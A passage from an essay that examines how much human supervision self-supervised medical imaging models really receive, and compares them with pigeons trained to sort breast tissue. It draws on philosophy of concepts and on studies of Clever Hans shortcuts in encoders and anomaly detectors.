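| Remove very small regions | Tumours are not specks |
| Keep only the largest connected region | Each patient has one tumour, in one piece |
| Combine the contrast-enhanced T1 result with the FLAIR result | Which part of a tumour shows up on which type of image |

The first step produced 98,354 healthy slices. Experts had outlined the tumours in every scan, and the researchers presumably used those outlines to separate the slices. The healthy slices still came from people with brain tumours, so some may show tissue that a tumour elsewhere has pushed out of place, or contain scattered cancer cells that nobody could see. The network would then learn to treat these as normal.

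Most anomaly detectors of this kind use the absolute residual, |*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ|. Comas-Quiles and colleagues used the signed difference, *x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ, and looked for high values, which they say reduces noise. This rule therefore doesn't count a tumour that is darker than the reconstruction as an anomaly. Most of the tumours the system missed were dark on contrast-enhanced T1 images. Anyone who knew the rule could have predicted this failure, which supports Lao's reply about performance.

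The threshold was

τ = max(0.2 *r*_max, 1.2)

where *r*_max is the largest difference in brightness, measured in standard deviations of the scan's brightness. If *r*_max is 10, the threshold is 2. If *r*_max is 5, a fifth of it would be only 1, so the threshold is 1.2. Comas-Quiles and colleagues chose these values to give the best validation results, which they could only calculate by comparing the system's regions with expert outlines.

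Using expert outlines to pick the threshold from 100 settings conveys at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). A full outline of a single slice, by contrast, marks whether each of its 57,600 pixels belongs to the tumour. The choice of threshold therefore could not have taught the system what tumours look like.

Keeping only the largest region helps when a patient has one tumour, because it removes false alarms elsewhere. It always misses some tumours when a patient has several separate ones, and the training scans included patients with brain metastases, which often occur in groups. Comas-Quiles and colleagues acknowledge that the rule lowers their Dice score, which rates each tumour separately.

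They also tried refining the outlines with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general segmentation program trained on a huge collection of outlined photographs. SAM improved the outlines of the swollen tissue around tumours but lowered the Dice score for whole tumours to 0.371. The reported 0.422 comes from the version without SAM.

The 89.4% detection rate needs the most caution. Comas-Quiles and colleagues counted a tumour as detected if the Dice score for the whole tumour was above zero, so one voxel shared by the tumour and the marked region was enough. If each contains 10,000 voxels and they share one, the Dice score is 0.0001. A program that marked the entire brain would detect every tumour by this definition. The rate means that the marked region overlapped the tumour at all in about 403 of the 451 scans. It doesn't measure false alarms in healthy people, and the researchers call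 for tests on healthy scans.

"Unsupervised" fairly describes how the network learned to rebuild healthy slices, but not the whole system. Lao proposes that researchers disclose six things: any pretraining, whether they adapted the pretrained parts, the pretraining data, how they selected images, which differences the network learned to ignore, and whether they tuned anything on evaluation data. These disclosures would have revealed the choice of healthy slices and probably the tuning of the threshold. But the list doesn't directly cover rules applied after training, such as keeping only bright regions or only the largest one.

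### Is choosing healthy scans a form of labelling?

Someone who sorts images into "healthy" and "tumour" gives each image a label with two possible values. If a share *p* of the images contain tumours, the label conveys on average

*h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits.

Labelling each image as tumour or healthy provides an average of 1 bit of information per image when half the images contain tumours, and about 0.29 bits when one in twenty does. Discarding the tumour images and training on the rest uses the same information, even though the network never receives the label "healthy".

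A network trained only on healthy images can't learn that tumours have crowded nuclei or bright rims, as an ordinary classifier trained on both kinds of image can. The two networks learn different things from the sorting, but in both cases a person sorted the images.

If Comas-Quiles and colleagues had removed the slices with enlarged fluid cavities and kept the ones with tumours, the same network would have learned to rebuild tumours, and its errors would have pointed to enlarged cavities instead. The choice of healthy images determines what counts as an anomaly, so it is a weak form of teaching.

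How specific the teaching is depends on how people choose the images. In this system, the healthy slices were those without tumours or the swelling around them, which were the anomalies in the scans. The Frotscher benchmark used scans of volunteers assumed to be free of brain disease in general, so this selection was not specific to tumours.

Some systems go further and add artificial abnormalities. In *Anatomy-aware self-supervised learning for anomaly detection in chest radiographs*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2023) trained a network on normal chest X-rays into which a program had pasted artificial anomalies. The program first located the lungs by their brightness so that it could take the anatomy into account. No radiologist labelled an abnormal image, but someone had to decide what an abnormality should look like. The researchers say that the artificial anomalies resemble real ones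 and help the network recognise them. The system reached AUCs of 0.921, 0.787 and 0.819 on three collections, which they describe as the best results for unsupervised anomaly detection.

### Captions and radiology reports

Radiologists routinely write reports, so text about medical images often exists before anyone plans to train a network. In *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning*, Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022) trained CheXzero on 377,110 chest X-rays, each paired with its report. The training was contrastive, with the report in place of a second view of the image. To look for a condition, CheXzero compares how well an X-ray matches two phrases, such as "consolidation" and "no consolidation" (consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

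CheXzero's average AUC over five conditions was 0.889, compared with 0.931 for the best system trained on labels. The correlation between its answers and the reference standard was 0.523, about the same as the 0.530 for three radiologists. The AUC of 0.889 comes from the ten versions of the network that scored best on a labelled validation set. The best single version reached 0.878.

Tiu and colleagues call the method self-supervised and say that it uses no explicit labels, but they also describe the images as "naturally labelled" by the reports. Two facts support the first description. Nobody wrote the reports to train a network or from a fixed list of categories, and CheXzero could look for findings that no one had annotated for it. On a Spanish collection, its AUC was at least 0.7 for 38 of 57 findings.

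But the radiology reports may still name a finding that nobody annotated. Tiu and colleagues mention programs that extract category labels from such reports, and researchers use those labels for ordinary supervised training. If a program can extract a label from a sentence, the sentence already contained that information. So CheXzero was taught about the conditions that radiologists named, though in a less tidy form than a list of labels.

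Reports can also teach a network to ignore differences between images. Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*, point out that many healthy chest X-rays carry the same short phrase, "No cardiopulmonary process". When a network is trained to match images to text, this shared phrase acts like an augmentation, encouraging similar embeddings for all of these X-rays even though the patients' anatomy differs.

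Pérez-García and colleagues trained an encoder, RAD-DINO, on 838,000 medical images without text, starting from DINOv2's weights. They used labelled probes to test it on seven chest conditions, scoring it out of 100 on how well it found positive cases with few false alarms. RAD-DINO averaged 52.8, compared with 51.3 for the best encoder trained with reports and 40.0 for CheXzero's encoder. The encoders had learned from different amounts of data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of text, but it does show that an encoder can separate these conditions well without reports. The labelled probe still had to supply the conditions' names.

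In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison using everyday photographs. They trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million images with the same network design, but gave captions only to CLIP. The two scored almost the same on ImageNet (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO). CLIP was far better at distinguishing car models (74.7% against 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% against 43.0%), though slightly worse on flowers. DINO's embeddings also depended more on colour and style.

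Captions seem to help most when people have different names for things that look much alike. If the same is true of tumours, reports would help little in separating tumour from fat, but more in separating closely related cancers. Larger networks trained only on images may narrow the gap with those trained on captions as well. Fan and colleagues trained both kinds on the same web images and tested them on questions about pictures. From 5 billion weights upwards, the image-only networks did better on average. However, a language model answered the questions, and the researchers had trained it further on examples with text.

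### A scale of teaching

These cases suggest a scale based on how much the human contribution says about tumours:

| What people supply | What it says about tumours | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Category labels or outlines | Which images or regions are tumours | The liver cancer system; a linear probe that finds tumours |
| Reports or captions | What people call the things in an image | TITAN; CheXzero, for chest conditions |
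| Artificial lesions | Roughly what an abnormality looks like | Disyre; the system of Sato and colleagues |
| A choice of healthy images | What does not count as abnormal | The autoencoder of Comas-Quiles and colleagues; the memory bank in AnomalyDINO |
| Curation and augmentations | Which images to learn from and which differences to ignore | UNI; HPL before pathologists named its clusters |
| General inductive bias | Nothing specific | K-means; slot attention; grouping by motion |

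Someone who had never heard of tumours could make most of the contribution in the lowest two rows. One exception is removing artefacts from HPL's clusters.

The scale ranks information by kind, not amount. A million reports can teach a network far more than ten labels. Parts of the same system can belong in different rows. The autoencoder of Comas-Quiles and colleagues learned from images selected as healthy, but the threshold that turns its errors into a tumour outline depends on expert outlines.

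Teaching a system about one category also doesn't count as teaching it about another. PatchCore's encoder learned from ImageNet labels for categories such as dogs and cars, and any help this gave with brain tumours came through general features such as edges and textures. We can therefore call a system untaught about tumours if people supplied nothing that required them to know which tissue was tumour.

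UNI's encoder nearly meets this stricter definition. But medical judgement influenced which tissue reached the microscope. Hospitals mostly take tissue samples where a doctor suspects disease, so tumours are far more common on pathology slides than in the body as a whole.

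## Telling things apart and having a concept of them

UNI learned to separate tumour patches from other tissue with almost no teaching about tumours, whereas pigeons have learned a similar skill through explicit teaching. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) rewarded pigeons with food for telling malignant breast tissue from benign. The birds became good at it, but few people would say they had learned what cancer is. A learner can evidently be taught to sort by a category without acquiring the concept, so having a concept must take more than sorting.

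### Pigeons that sort breast tissue

Levenson and colleagues used 144 images of stained breast tissue, 48 at each of three magnifications. Half were benign and half malignant, and a pathologist had picked fairly clear examples. On each trial, a hungry pigeon pecked at an image on a touchscreen and then at a blue or a yellow button. The correct button produced a food pellet. After a wrong choice, the same image came back until the bird chose correctly.

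Four birds worked with colour images. In 15 days their accuracy at the lowest magnification rose from 50%, the level of guessing, to 85%. The researchers then mixed in images that the birds had never seen, to check that they had not simply memorised the others. Other pigeons took similar tests with mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast:

| Task | Familiar images, first test day | New images, first test day |
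|---|---|---|
| Benign or malignant tissue, in colour | 87% | 85% |
| Mammograms with or without tiny calcium deposits | 83% | 69% |
| Mammograms of benign or malignant masses | 71% | 50% |

The tissue result doesn't depend entirely on colour. Four other birds trained on images in a single purple hue, with brightness matched between the two classes. They learned the training images just as well but scored only about 70% on new ones. Colour and brightness evidently helped, though the birds could also use shape or texture. Some of their regular mistakes fit this explanation. The benign image that gave them most trouble had densely packed cells, while one of the difficult malignant images had few cells and much of the pink supporting tissue typical of benign ones.

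The pigeons did not learn to classify new images of masses. After 80 days of training, two birds were right on about 80% of the training images and two on about 60%. On new images they started at chance and averaged 44% over the next four days. Levenson and colleagues concluded that the birds had memorised the training images. Radiologists scored about 80% on these masses, so the images contained useful information. But each bird had trained on only 20 images, so the experiment can't show that no pigeon could learn the task from more.

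When the researchers added up the votes of four birds on the purple images, the AUC rose to 0.99, compared with 0.73 to 0.85 for single birds. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because by then the birds had trained on all of those images.

The training linked an appearance to a button, and the button to food. Nothing in it concerned cells that multiply and invade. If the researchers had swapped the buttons from the start, the birds would presumably have learned the opposite rule just as easily. This is a good reason to doubt that the birds had a concept of cancer, but it doesn't establish what they were missing.

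### What a concept might require

Philosophers have suggested several things that a concept involves and sorting does not. Put together, they give this argument:

1. Someone who has a concept can draw inferences with it.
2. Someone who has a concept can misapply it by her own standard.
3. A concept of a thing like a tumour refers to something beyond the image.
4. A system can sort images accurately without meeting any of these conditions.
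5. So sorting images accurately is not enough for having a concept.

The conclusion needs only the fourth premise and one of the first three. It leaves open whether a system that sorts well might have the concept for some other reason. Having a concept also doesn't require being able to sort. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could think about elms and ask whether one was diseased.

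Robert Brandom illustrates the first premise with a parrot that has learned to say "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot doesn't treat "red" as following from "scarlet" or as ruling out "green", so for Brandom it responds reliably to red things but has no concept of red. A pathologist, by contrast, can infer from a diagnosis of cancer what may happen to the patient.

Inference may be only half of what a concept does. Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, follow the philosopher Claude Panaccio in giving concepts two roles. The representational role lets us recognise things and picture them, and the inferential role lets us reason about them. Someone who has never seen a platypus may know that it is a mammal without being able to recognise or picture one. A small child may recognise dogs but be able to conclude almost nothing about them. It is hard to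 say how many inferences the child would need to make before she had the concept "dog", which suggests that having a concept is a matter of degree.

Sorting can also support predictions. HPL's clusters helped predict which lung cancer patients would relapse, but only because researchers had fitted the clusters to records of other patients' outcomes. The encoder had no information about relapse to connect with the clusters. A system that joined an image encoder to a language model could make such connections, and Beckmann and colleagues treat language models as models of the inferential role. The first premise therefore counts against encoders like UNI but not against machines in general.

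The second premise concerns mistakes. A pathologist who calls a scar a tumour will withdraw the diagnosis if further tests show only scar tissue, because she was trying to identify tumours and can see that she failed. By contrast, Levenson and colleagues wanted to avoid teaching their pigeons anything about the new test images. They gave the birds food whichever button they chose, so choices counted as wrong only in the researchers' scoring.

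However, the standard often comes from other people. Tyler Burge described a patient who believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the belief is false, but the patient needs a doctor to tell him so. He still seems to have the concept, since otherwise he could not have a false belief about arthritis. The premise must therefore change to require only that the thinker accept that there is a standard, even if other people know it better. In 1999, Colin Allen proposed a more modest test for animals. He argued that there is good evidence that an animal has a concept if it sorts things, detects some of its own sorting errors and learns to sort better as a result. The pigeons improved after errors, but they learned of those errors from the missing pellet, and an encoder with frozen weights doesn't improve at all.

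As for the third premise, a pathologist's diagnosis is about a mass in a patient's body, and she can think about that mass after a surgeon has removed it. A critic might reply that an encoder's output is also about something outside the image. Tumours cause the appearances the encoder responds to, much as fire causes smoke, so its output carries information about tumours. But causation alone does not determine what the output is about, because the output also carries information about crowded nuclei, dark stain and the pixels themselves. Similarly, the pigeons' pecks carried information about the coming pellet as well as about tumours.

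The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith suggests that what is missing is representation, which he places in a "middle distance" between direct causal contact and no connection at all, according to Drossbucket's blog review *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022). A pathologist's thought about a tumour that is no longer there fits this description, whereas a pigeon's peck depends on the image in front of it.

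I would put the most weight on the third premise.

 It survives its objection better than the other two, and it is enough for the conclusion.

### Husserl on unseen sides

Husserl's account of perception offers a condition between sorting things and having a full concept of them. We never see the whole of a thing at once. Someone looking at a ball sees only its front but perceives a ball that has a back. Husserl called each partial appearance an adumbration. Briedis (2018), in *Enactive Theory of Radiology Imaging*, applies this account to medical images and describes a material thing as the identity in its many appearances and properties.

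The perceiver connects these appearances by taking them as appearances of the same thing and expecting them to change in certain ways as she moves. If she walks round the ball, she expects to see its back, which she assumes has some colour and shape without knowing exactly which. These expectations can fail. In one of Husserl's examples, a ball that looked evenly red and round turns out to be green and dented at the back. The perceiver still takes it to be the same ball, but she corrects her view of what it was like all along.

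Infants who look longer at two short rods than at one long rod may have this kind of expectation about what the box was hiding. We can ask about each of the three separately for a network.

### Ignoring a change of view and predicting it

Let *x* be an image, *a* a change of view, *T*ₐ*x* the image after that change, and *f* the encoder. There are two ways for the encoder to treat the images as showing the same thing:

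- An invariant encoder gives both images the same embedding: *f*(*T*ₐ*x*) = *f*(*x*).
- A predictive encoder works with a second network, *g*, which calculates the new embedding from the old one and a description of the change: *f*(*T*ₐ*x*) ≈ *g*(*f*(*x*), *a*).

The invariant encoder meets Husserl's first condition by discarding whatever changes between views. Its embedding therefore can't be used to predict how the next view will differ. An encoder has to keep the discarded information to meet the second condition.

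On a single slice of a chest CT scan, a blood vessel and a metastasis can look virtually the same (Briedis and Briediene, 2019, *Phenomenological analysis of diagnostic radiology*). Radiologists tell them apart partly by location and partly by looking at neighbouring slices, where the vessel continues and the metastasis appears as a separate lump.

Suppose a spot has a brightness of 0.9 on one slice, and a predictive system expects 0.9 at the same place a few slices further on. If the spot is a vessel running straight through the slices, the true value might be 0.88, an error of 0.02. If it is a small metastasis that ends before the later slice, the value might be 0.2, an error of 0.7. An encoder trained to give neighbouring slices the same embedding would have learned to ignore the change in brightness that distinguishes the two.

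UNI's training combined both approaches. Matching the outputs for different crops encourages invariance, while predicting the output for hidden squares requires something like an expectation about what is not shown. But the hidden squares were parts of a flat picture, so the training did not include the tissue above and below the slice, which contains the other sides of the tumour.

Ali Eslami and colleagues came closer to meeting Husserl's condition in 2018. Their network received a few views of a simulated room, with the camera's position for each, and learned to draw the room from a new position. When the views left part of the room uncertain, the network could draw several versions of it, which is a little like Husserl's open expectations.

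In 2024, Quentin Garrido and colleagues trained networks to predict how an alteration, such as a change of colour, would affect an image's embedding. Depending on the settings, the encoders were more invariant or more predictive. The more invariant encoders tended to do better on linear probes. If the same is true in pathology, linear probing, the usual test of whether an encoder separates tumours, favours encoders that discard what Husserl's second condition requires.

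The third condition, correcting one's view when an expectation fails, takes time. Beckmann and colleagues note that networks don't process an image over time as humans do. For example, the face-recognition network DeepFace relies on the eyes and mouth but doesn't process one after the other. A network that processes video could revise its estimate from frame to frame, so this limit applies mainly to encoders of single images.

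Even a network that met all three conditions would only have constituted an object. It might predict how a lump looks from the other side without predicting that the lump will grow. The concept of a tumour also includes expectations about next year's scan and the effects of treatment.

### What radiologists bring to an image

Briedis and Briediene studied such expectations in practice, concentrating on suspected cancer. Briedis observed radiologists in twelve two-hour sessions, and Briediene drew on her own work as a radiologist.

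In one mammogram, poor positioning has left part of the chest muscle outside the picture, and dense tissue bulges into the space between the muscle and the gland. An experienced radiologist may suspect cancer from this change in the usual anatomy before any tumour can be identified. In another mammogram, overlapping layers of normal tissue near the nipple look like a mass. A real mass elsewhere in the same breast has spiky edges, and radiologists experience it as piercing or spreading into its surroundings. Both judgements depend on what the tissue is doing in the body, which a description of its shape alone would leave out.

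In his earlier study, at a children's hospital in Memphis, Briedis argues that radiologists often notice that something is out of place before they identify it. He describes a professor who saw an abnormal mass between the spleen and the wall of the abdomen, and only then measured it. This resembles anomaly detection, except that the radiologist also looks for a cause. An unusual area high in the abdomen, for example, can point to a blockage lower down.

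*Imaging cancer* makes the stronger claim that radiologists enact cancer through meaningful action instead of recognising it in a static picture. This is more plausible as a claim about detection, which often depends on scrolling, adjusting the contrast or comparing an older scan. If it meant that the cancer itself depended on the radiologist, a biopsy could prove it wrong.

Expectations also cause mistakes. Briedis shows chest scans on which radiologists missed malignant masses close to the airways or the lining of the lung, where they were used to seeing large structures. In a 2013 experiment, Trafton Drew and colleagues inserted a picture of a gorilla into a chest scan, and 20 of 24 radiologists searching for lung nodules failed to report it.

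These observations show how radiologists work and describe their work, but they don't measure how much the expectations contribute to accuracy. Briedis and Briediene chose examples that illustrate their theory and had no comparison group. The pigeons reached 85% accuracy on breast tissue without any knowledge of anatomy.

An expert's first glance may be similar to a pigeon's. Duin argues that people recognise things before they have reasons, and that they come up with features and names only when someone asks for them. A pathologist told him that a first look at a slide is occasionally enough for a correct diagnosis. Pathologists may differ from pigeons mostly in what they can do next, such as order another stain or reconsider a diagnosis because it doesn't fit the patient's history.

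### Can a network abstract a general category?

Cameron Buckner, a philosopher who defends a moderate form of empiricism, thinks that deep networks already do part of what a concept requires. His 2018 paper *Empiricism Without Magic* starts with John Locke's view that we form the general idea of a triangle by abstracting from particular triangles. George Berkeley objected that nobody can imagine a triangle of no particular shape. Buckner answers that convolutional networks, which apply the same feature detectors across an image, show how abstraction can work without anyone having to imagine such a triangle.

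These networks alternate two operations. One detects a feature at each place, and the other, pooling, keeps only the strongest response among neighbouring places. Suppose a detector for the edge of a gland gives these responses at four places:

- Image A, with an edge: (0, 5, 0, 0)
- Image B, with the same edge shifted slightly: (0, 0, 5, 0)
- Image C, with no edge: (0, 0, 0, 0)

Images A and B contain an edge and C does not, yet A is about 7.1 from B and only 5 from C. Pooling turns the three images into 5, 5 and 0, so A and B become identical and C is still 5 away. After many such layers, a network can give similar representations to pictures of chairs taken from different angles, even though their pixels have little in common. It then represents what the chairs share without needing an image of a chair of no particular shape.

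Buckner's argument explains how general categories could come from experience and a few general-purpose biases. UNI is a transformer and doesn't have these pooling layers, but training it to match altered views of the same image has a similar effect. The argument works less well for tumours than for chairs or glands, because this kind of abstraction finds what stays constant in appearance, and a solid mass of cells, a lepidic growth and a leukaemia may have no distinctive appearance in common.

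Beckmann and colleagues compare training a network to the way experience settles into habits, an idea they take from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. They think a concept is a process that such habits make possible, and they reject the idea that networks store symbols standing for things in the world. On their view, we imagine something red by reactivating the process that lets us see red things. They find a parallel in DeepDream, a technique that generates a picture of a category by adjusting an image until a trained classifier responds strongly for that category.

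The parallel is helpful, but it doesn't show that networks have concepts. Beckmann and colleagues describe concepts as conscious, and they compare networks with human experience without claiming that networks experience anything. They also argue that nobody can break a network's processing down into operations on symbols. The sparse autoencoders described earlier complicate that argument because they split embeddings into recognisable features, such as gland formation. But these features are not symbols that the network combines by rules, so a narrower version of the claim still holds.

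The pigeons sorted tissue without any words, so sorting doesn't always depend on concepts. In some cases, though, concepts do seem to affect it. Merleau-Ponty discussed patients who had lost the names of colours and could no longer group objects by colour, which may mean that words structure perception.

### Who divides the world into objects?

All of this assumes that there are tumours for a learner to find. Duin denies that patterns exist before someone observes them. A teacher could group a class of 30 children by temperament, size, or talent for arithmetic, but he says there are no patterns in the children until we define some.

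Duin supports this with further tests on his colon slides. A classifier he trained on the pathologists' diagnoses got 60% of the slides wrong, compared with 67% for guessing. The error fell to 51% when a program centred the sampled areas on blobs in the tissue instead of placing them on a regular grid. He takes such gains as a sign that a system needs human insight to recover the patterns.

But finding blobs requires no knowledge of cancer, so the improvement may only show that the first description of the slides was poor. Duin also writes that these patterns exist in the human mind "as well as in the data", which is hard to reconcile with his claim that they exist only in the observer. The example of the teacher has a similar weakness, because although the children can be grouped in many ways, some groupings allow better predictions than others, as one would expect if some categories are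 natural kinds.

Smith takes a position between realism, on which the world exists independently of us, and constructivism, on which objects are human constructs. In a talk summarised by New Savanna (2022), he says that each captures something true. He calls the process that connects them registration, which means finding the world intelligible as made up of objects and properties. *insanely complicated hopelessly inadequate*, in the London Review of Books, repeats his example of the islands in Georgian Bay, Ontario. On a map, each island has a clear outline. An aerial photograph also shows the land under the water, which makes it much harder to say where one island ends or how many there are. The rock is there whatever we think, but to count the islands we have to decide what to count as an island.

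A radiologist who outlines a diffuse glioma draws a sharp boundary that the tumour itself lacks. Smith argues that AI researchers need to explain how intelligence divides the world into objects, rather than assume that the world comes already divided. Slot attention is one attempt to do so, although its designers still usually choose the number of slots.

Smith also sets a much higher standard for registering something as an object, which Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who knew him for over 30 years, quotes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. There must be right and wrong for the system, the difference must matter to it, and it must take itself to be a knower. Smith thought in 2019 that no existing approach to AI would meet such demands. Mitchell agrees, and adds her own view that today's chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake.

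Having a concept may not require that anything matter to the one who has it. A pathologist who no longer cares about her work still knows what a tumour is. Smith could answer that she cares about getting things right in the rest of her life, and that this makes her diagnoses more than responses to a picture. The pigeons raise a different difficulty. Levenson and colleagues kept them at 85% of their normal weight, so choosing the right button mattered a great deal to them, but only because it brought food. They would have been just as satisfied with a pellet for calling a cancer benign.

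## What an error is when no category was given

By the only standard its training had supplied, a pigeon that earned a pellet for calling a cancer benign would have made no mistake. Self-supervised encoders are in a similar position. Their training has a standard of its own, but it concerns altered views of an image and not tumours. A system like this can go wrong in three ways:

- A training failure is poor performance at the training task itself, such as failing to match two views of one patch.
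- A mismatch is a difference between the system's grouping and the category a clinician would use.
- A harm occurs when someone acts on the system's output and a patient is worse off for it.

### One misplaced patch

Suppose a contrastive encoder receives a tumour patch from a hospital that stains its slides darkly. The patch has a similarity of 0.95 to the other view of itself. It has a similarity of 0.6 to one negative, a normal patch from the same hospital, and 0.2 to the other, a tumour patch from another hospital. At a temperature of 0.1, the InfoNCE loss is about 0.03, which is close to the minimum, so training has not failed.

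The nearest other patch shows normal tissue, so a pathologist would say that the encoder has put the tumour in the wrong place. But if the two negatives swapped similarities, making the other tumour the nearer one, the loss for this patch would be the same, because the formula adds up the negatives regardless of what they show.

The mismatch can harm a patient if, for example, a laboratory uses nearest neighbours to decide which slides a pathologist reads first. Because the patch counts as normal, the slide goes to the bottom of the pile and the patient waits longer for treatment. But if the slide contains 200 other tumour patches that the encoder placed correctly, misplacing one probably won't affect when the slide is read.

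Good performance at the training task is therefore weak evidence that a system can distinguish tumours. In the brain MRI benchmark by Frotscher and colleagues, most anomaly detectors did not find more lesions as they got better at their training task.

### Counting mistakes requires names

A confusion matrix, the usual record of a classifier's mistakes, counts how often the classifier gave each answer for each true category. A clustering algorithm gives no answers of this kind. Suppose it sorts 50 tumour patches and 50 normal ones into two clusters:

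| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 45 | 5 |
| Normal | 15 | 35 |

The row names come from a pathologist, but the columns have only numbers. The number of mistakes therefore depends on what we call each cluster, even though the patches in it stay the same. If we call cluster 1 "tumour" and cluster 2 "normal", the algorithm made 20 mistakes. If we swap the names, it made 80. If the 15 normal patches in cluster 1 are inflamed, and a pathologist calls that cluster "crowded nuclei", the algorithm may have made hardly any.

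The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a general form of this problem in the 1980s. Suppose an animal's brain enters a certain state when the animal sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow on a dark night. We would like to say that the animal mistakes the cow for a horse, but the state could equally stand for "horse, or cow on a dark night", in which case the animal was right both times. Cluster 1 could likewise stand for "tumour or inflamed tissue".

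One common reply is that a state represents whatever it has the function of detecting, and that a history of selection or learning determines that function. On this view, a self-supervised encoder can fail at its training task, but it can be mistaken about tumours only once people use it to detect them, because nothing in its training rewarded it for doing so.

### X-rays that look alike because of their text

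A grouping can also match the clinician's category for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. In their 2024 preprint *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for the effect in encoders and anomaly detectors.

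Their medical example imitates the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when images of the disease were scarce. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all from before the pandemic, with 535 from a public collection on GitHub, of which 342 showed COVID-19 and 193 did not. The researchers used a frozen encoder, PubMedCLIP, to turn the X-rays into embeddings, then trained a linear classifier on the labelled embeddings. PubMedCLIP had learned from medical images paired with captions, so people had supplied some information about what the images showed, although the researchers count it as unsupervised.

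| Test images | Balanced accuracy | Healthy or other cases called COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| All 140 | 88.6% | 14% |
| GitHub: 70 with COVID-19, 25 without | 75.2% | 40% |
| NIH: 45 without COVID-19 | 100% | 0% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that the classifier got right. The problem doesn't show in the overall figure because most of the negatives are easy NIH images. The 40% is ten X-rays out of 25, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 59%. Even about 23% would be poor for a diagnostic test.

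To find out what made two X-rays similar, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with a network's output and divides it among the signals that produced it, in proportion to what each contributed, working back layer by layer to the pixels. BiLRP divides the similarity between two images among pairs of places, one in each image:

*R*ⱼⱼ′ = Σₖₖ′ ( *z*ⱼₖ *z*ⱼ′ₖ′ / Σⱼⱼ′ *z*ⱼₖ *z*ⱼ′ₖ′ ) *R*ₖₖ′

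- *R*ₖₖ′ is the part of the similarity that belongs to signal *k* in the first image and signal *k*′ in the second.
- *z*ⱼₖ is what signal *j*, one layer further down, contributed to signal *k*.
- *R*ⱼⱼ′ is the part that the method passes down to the pair *j* and *j*′.

Suppose each embedding is a single number. The first image's embedding is 3, with 1 from the lungs and 2 from printed text. The second image's is 4, with 1 from the lungs and 3 from text. Their similarity is 3 × 4 = 12. Multiplying text by text contributes 2 × 3 = 6 of that, and multiplying lungs by lungs contributes only 1 × 1 = 1.

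In the COVID-19 X-rays, the similarity came mainly from text and other marks on the images. Maps of the classifier's decisions showed that it also used marks as evidence against the disease, typically those in the upper right corner, where NIH images had them. The negative images from GitHub had different marks, so the classifier often classified them as positive. This explanation is convincing but incomplete, because the two collections may differ in other ways and the preprint reports no test with the text erased. It also doesn't report a fix for this classifier.

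### Garbage trucks and fish

Kauffmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers to sort ImageNet photographs of eight kinds of truck, using embeddings from several encoders. CLIP's embeddings of garbage trucks were similar partly because of a text logo in the corner of the pictures. When the researchers pasted such a logo onto every test image, accuracy with CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and 55.1% of the errors were other trucks misclassified as garbage trucks. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, the two encoders trained without captions.

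The repair was to delete the feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text. (A feature map records where in the image one detector responds.) With five maps deleted, accuracy was 85.2% on the original images and 85.0% on those with logos. With 20 deleted, it was 81.2% on both, so the larger deletion also removed something useful.

SimCLR and Barlow Twins had a different weakness. People often hold up certain kinds of fish for the camera, and both encoders represented the people more strongly than the fish. On images that contained people, after the researchers balanced the classes, Barlow Twins fell from 83.1% to 75.6% and SimCLR from 82.2% to 78.6%. A network trained with labels fell only from 86.2% to 84.2% on these images, but it fell to 81.9% on images without people, a larger drop than Barlow Twins had there, so it may have relied on people too. The mix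 of fish differed between these sets, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

HPL also used Barlow Twins to train its encoder for lung cancer. HPL doesn't necessarily have the same flaw, because tissue tiles have no central object like the fisherman, but a conspicuous feature that survives every alteration could have a similar effect.

### A defect detector and a change of resizing

The third example, D2Neighbors, detects anomalies in factory products. It compares a photograph, pixel by pixel, with photographs of flawless products, and its score is roughly the squared distance to the nearest ones. Kauffmann and colleagues studied five types of product on which it did well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. They measured success with the F1 score, which applies the Dice formula to counts of images instead of pixels.

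They then changed the program that shrinks each photograph before the detector receives it. The original program kept single pixels and discarded the rest, which left fine, grainy noise. The new one smoothed neighbouring pixels together. This improved the pictures, but the share of defective products that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%.

| Detector | Original resizing | New resizing | New resizing, after repair |
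|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors with absolute instead of squared differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

To explain the misses, the researchers split each picture into coarse and fine wave patterns and used LRP to divide the anomaly score among them. Part of the score came from the defect and part from fine noise across the whole picture. Suppose the threshold is 10, and a cracked bottle scores 7 for the crack and 5 for noise. The total is 12, so the detector flags the bottle. If the new program reduces the noise score to 1, the total falls to 8 and the bottle passes inspection, although the crack is as large as before.

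The fix was to blur every image before training and testing, so that the detector never receives the fine noise. This worked for all the detectors in the table, including PatchCore, which compares embeddings instead of pixels. Blurring would need more care in medicine, because a blur strong enough to remove noise might also remove the tiny calcium deposits that radiologists look for in mammograms.

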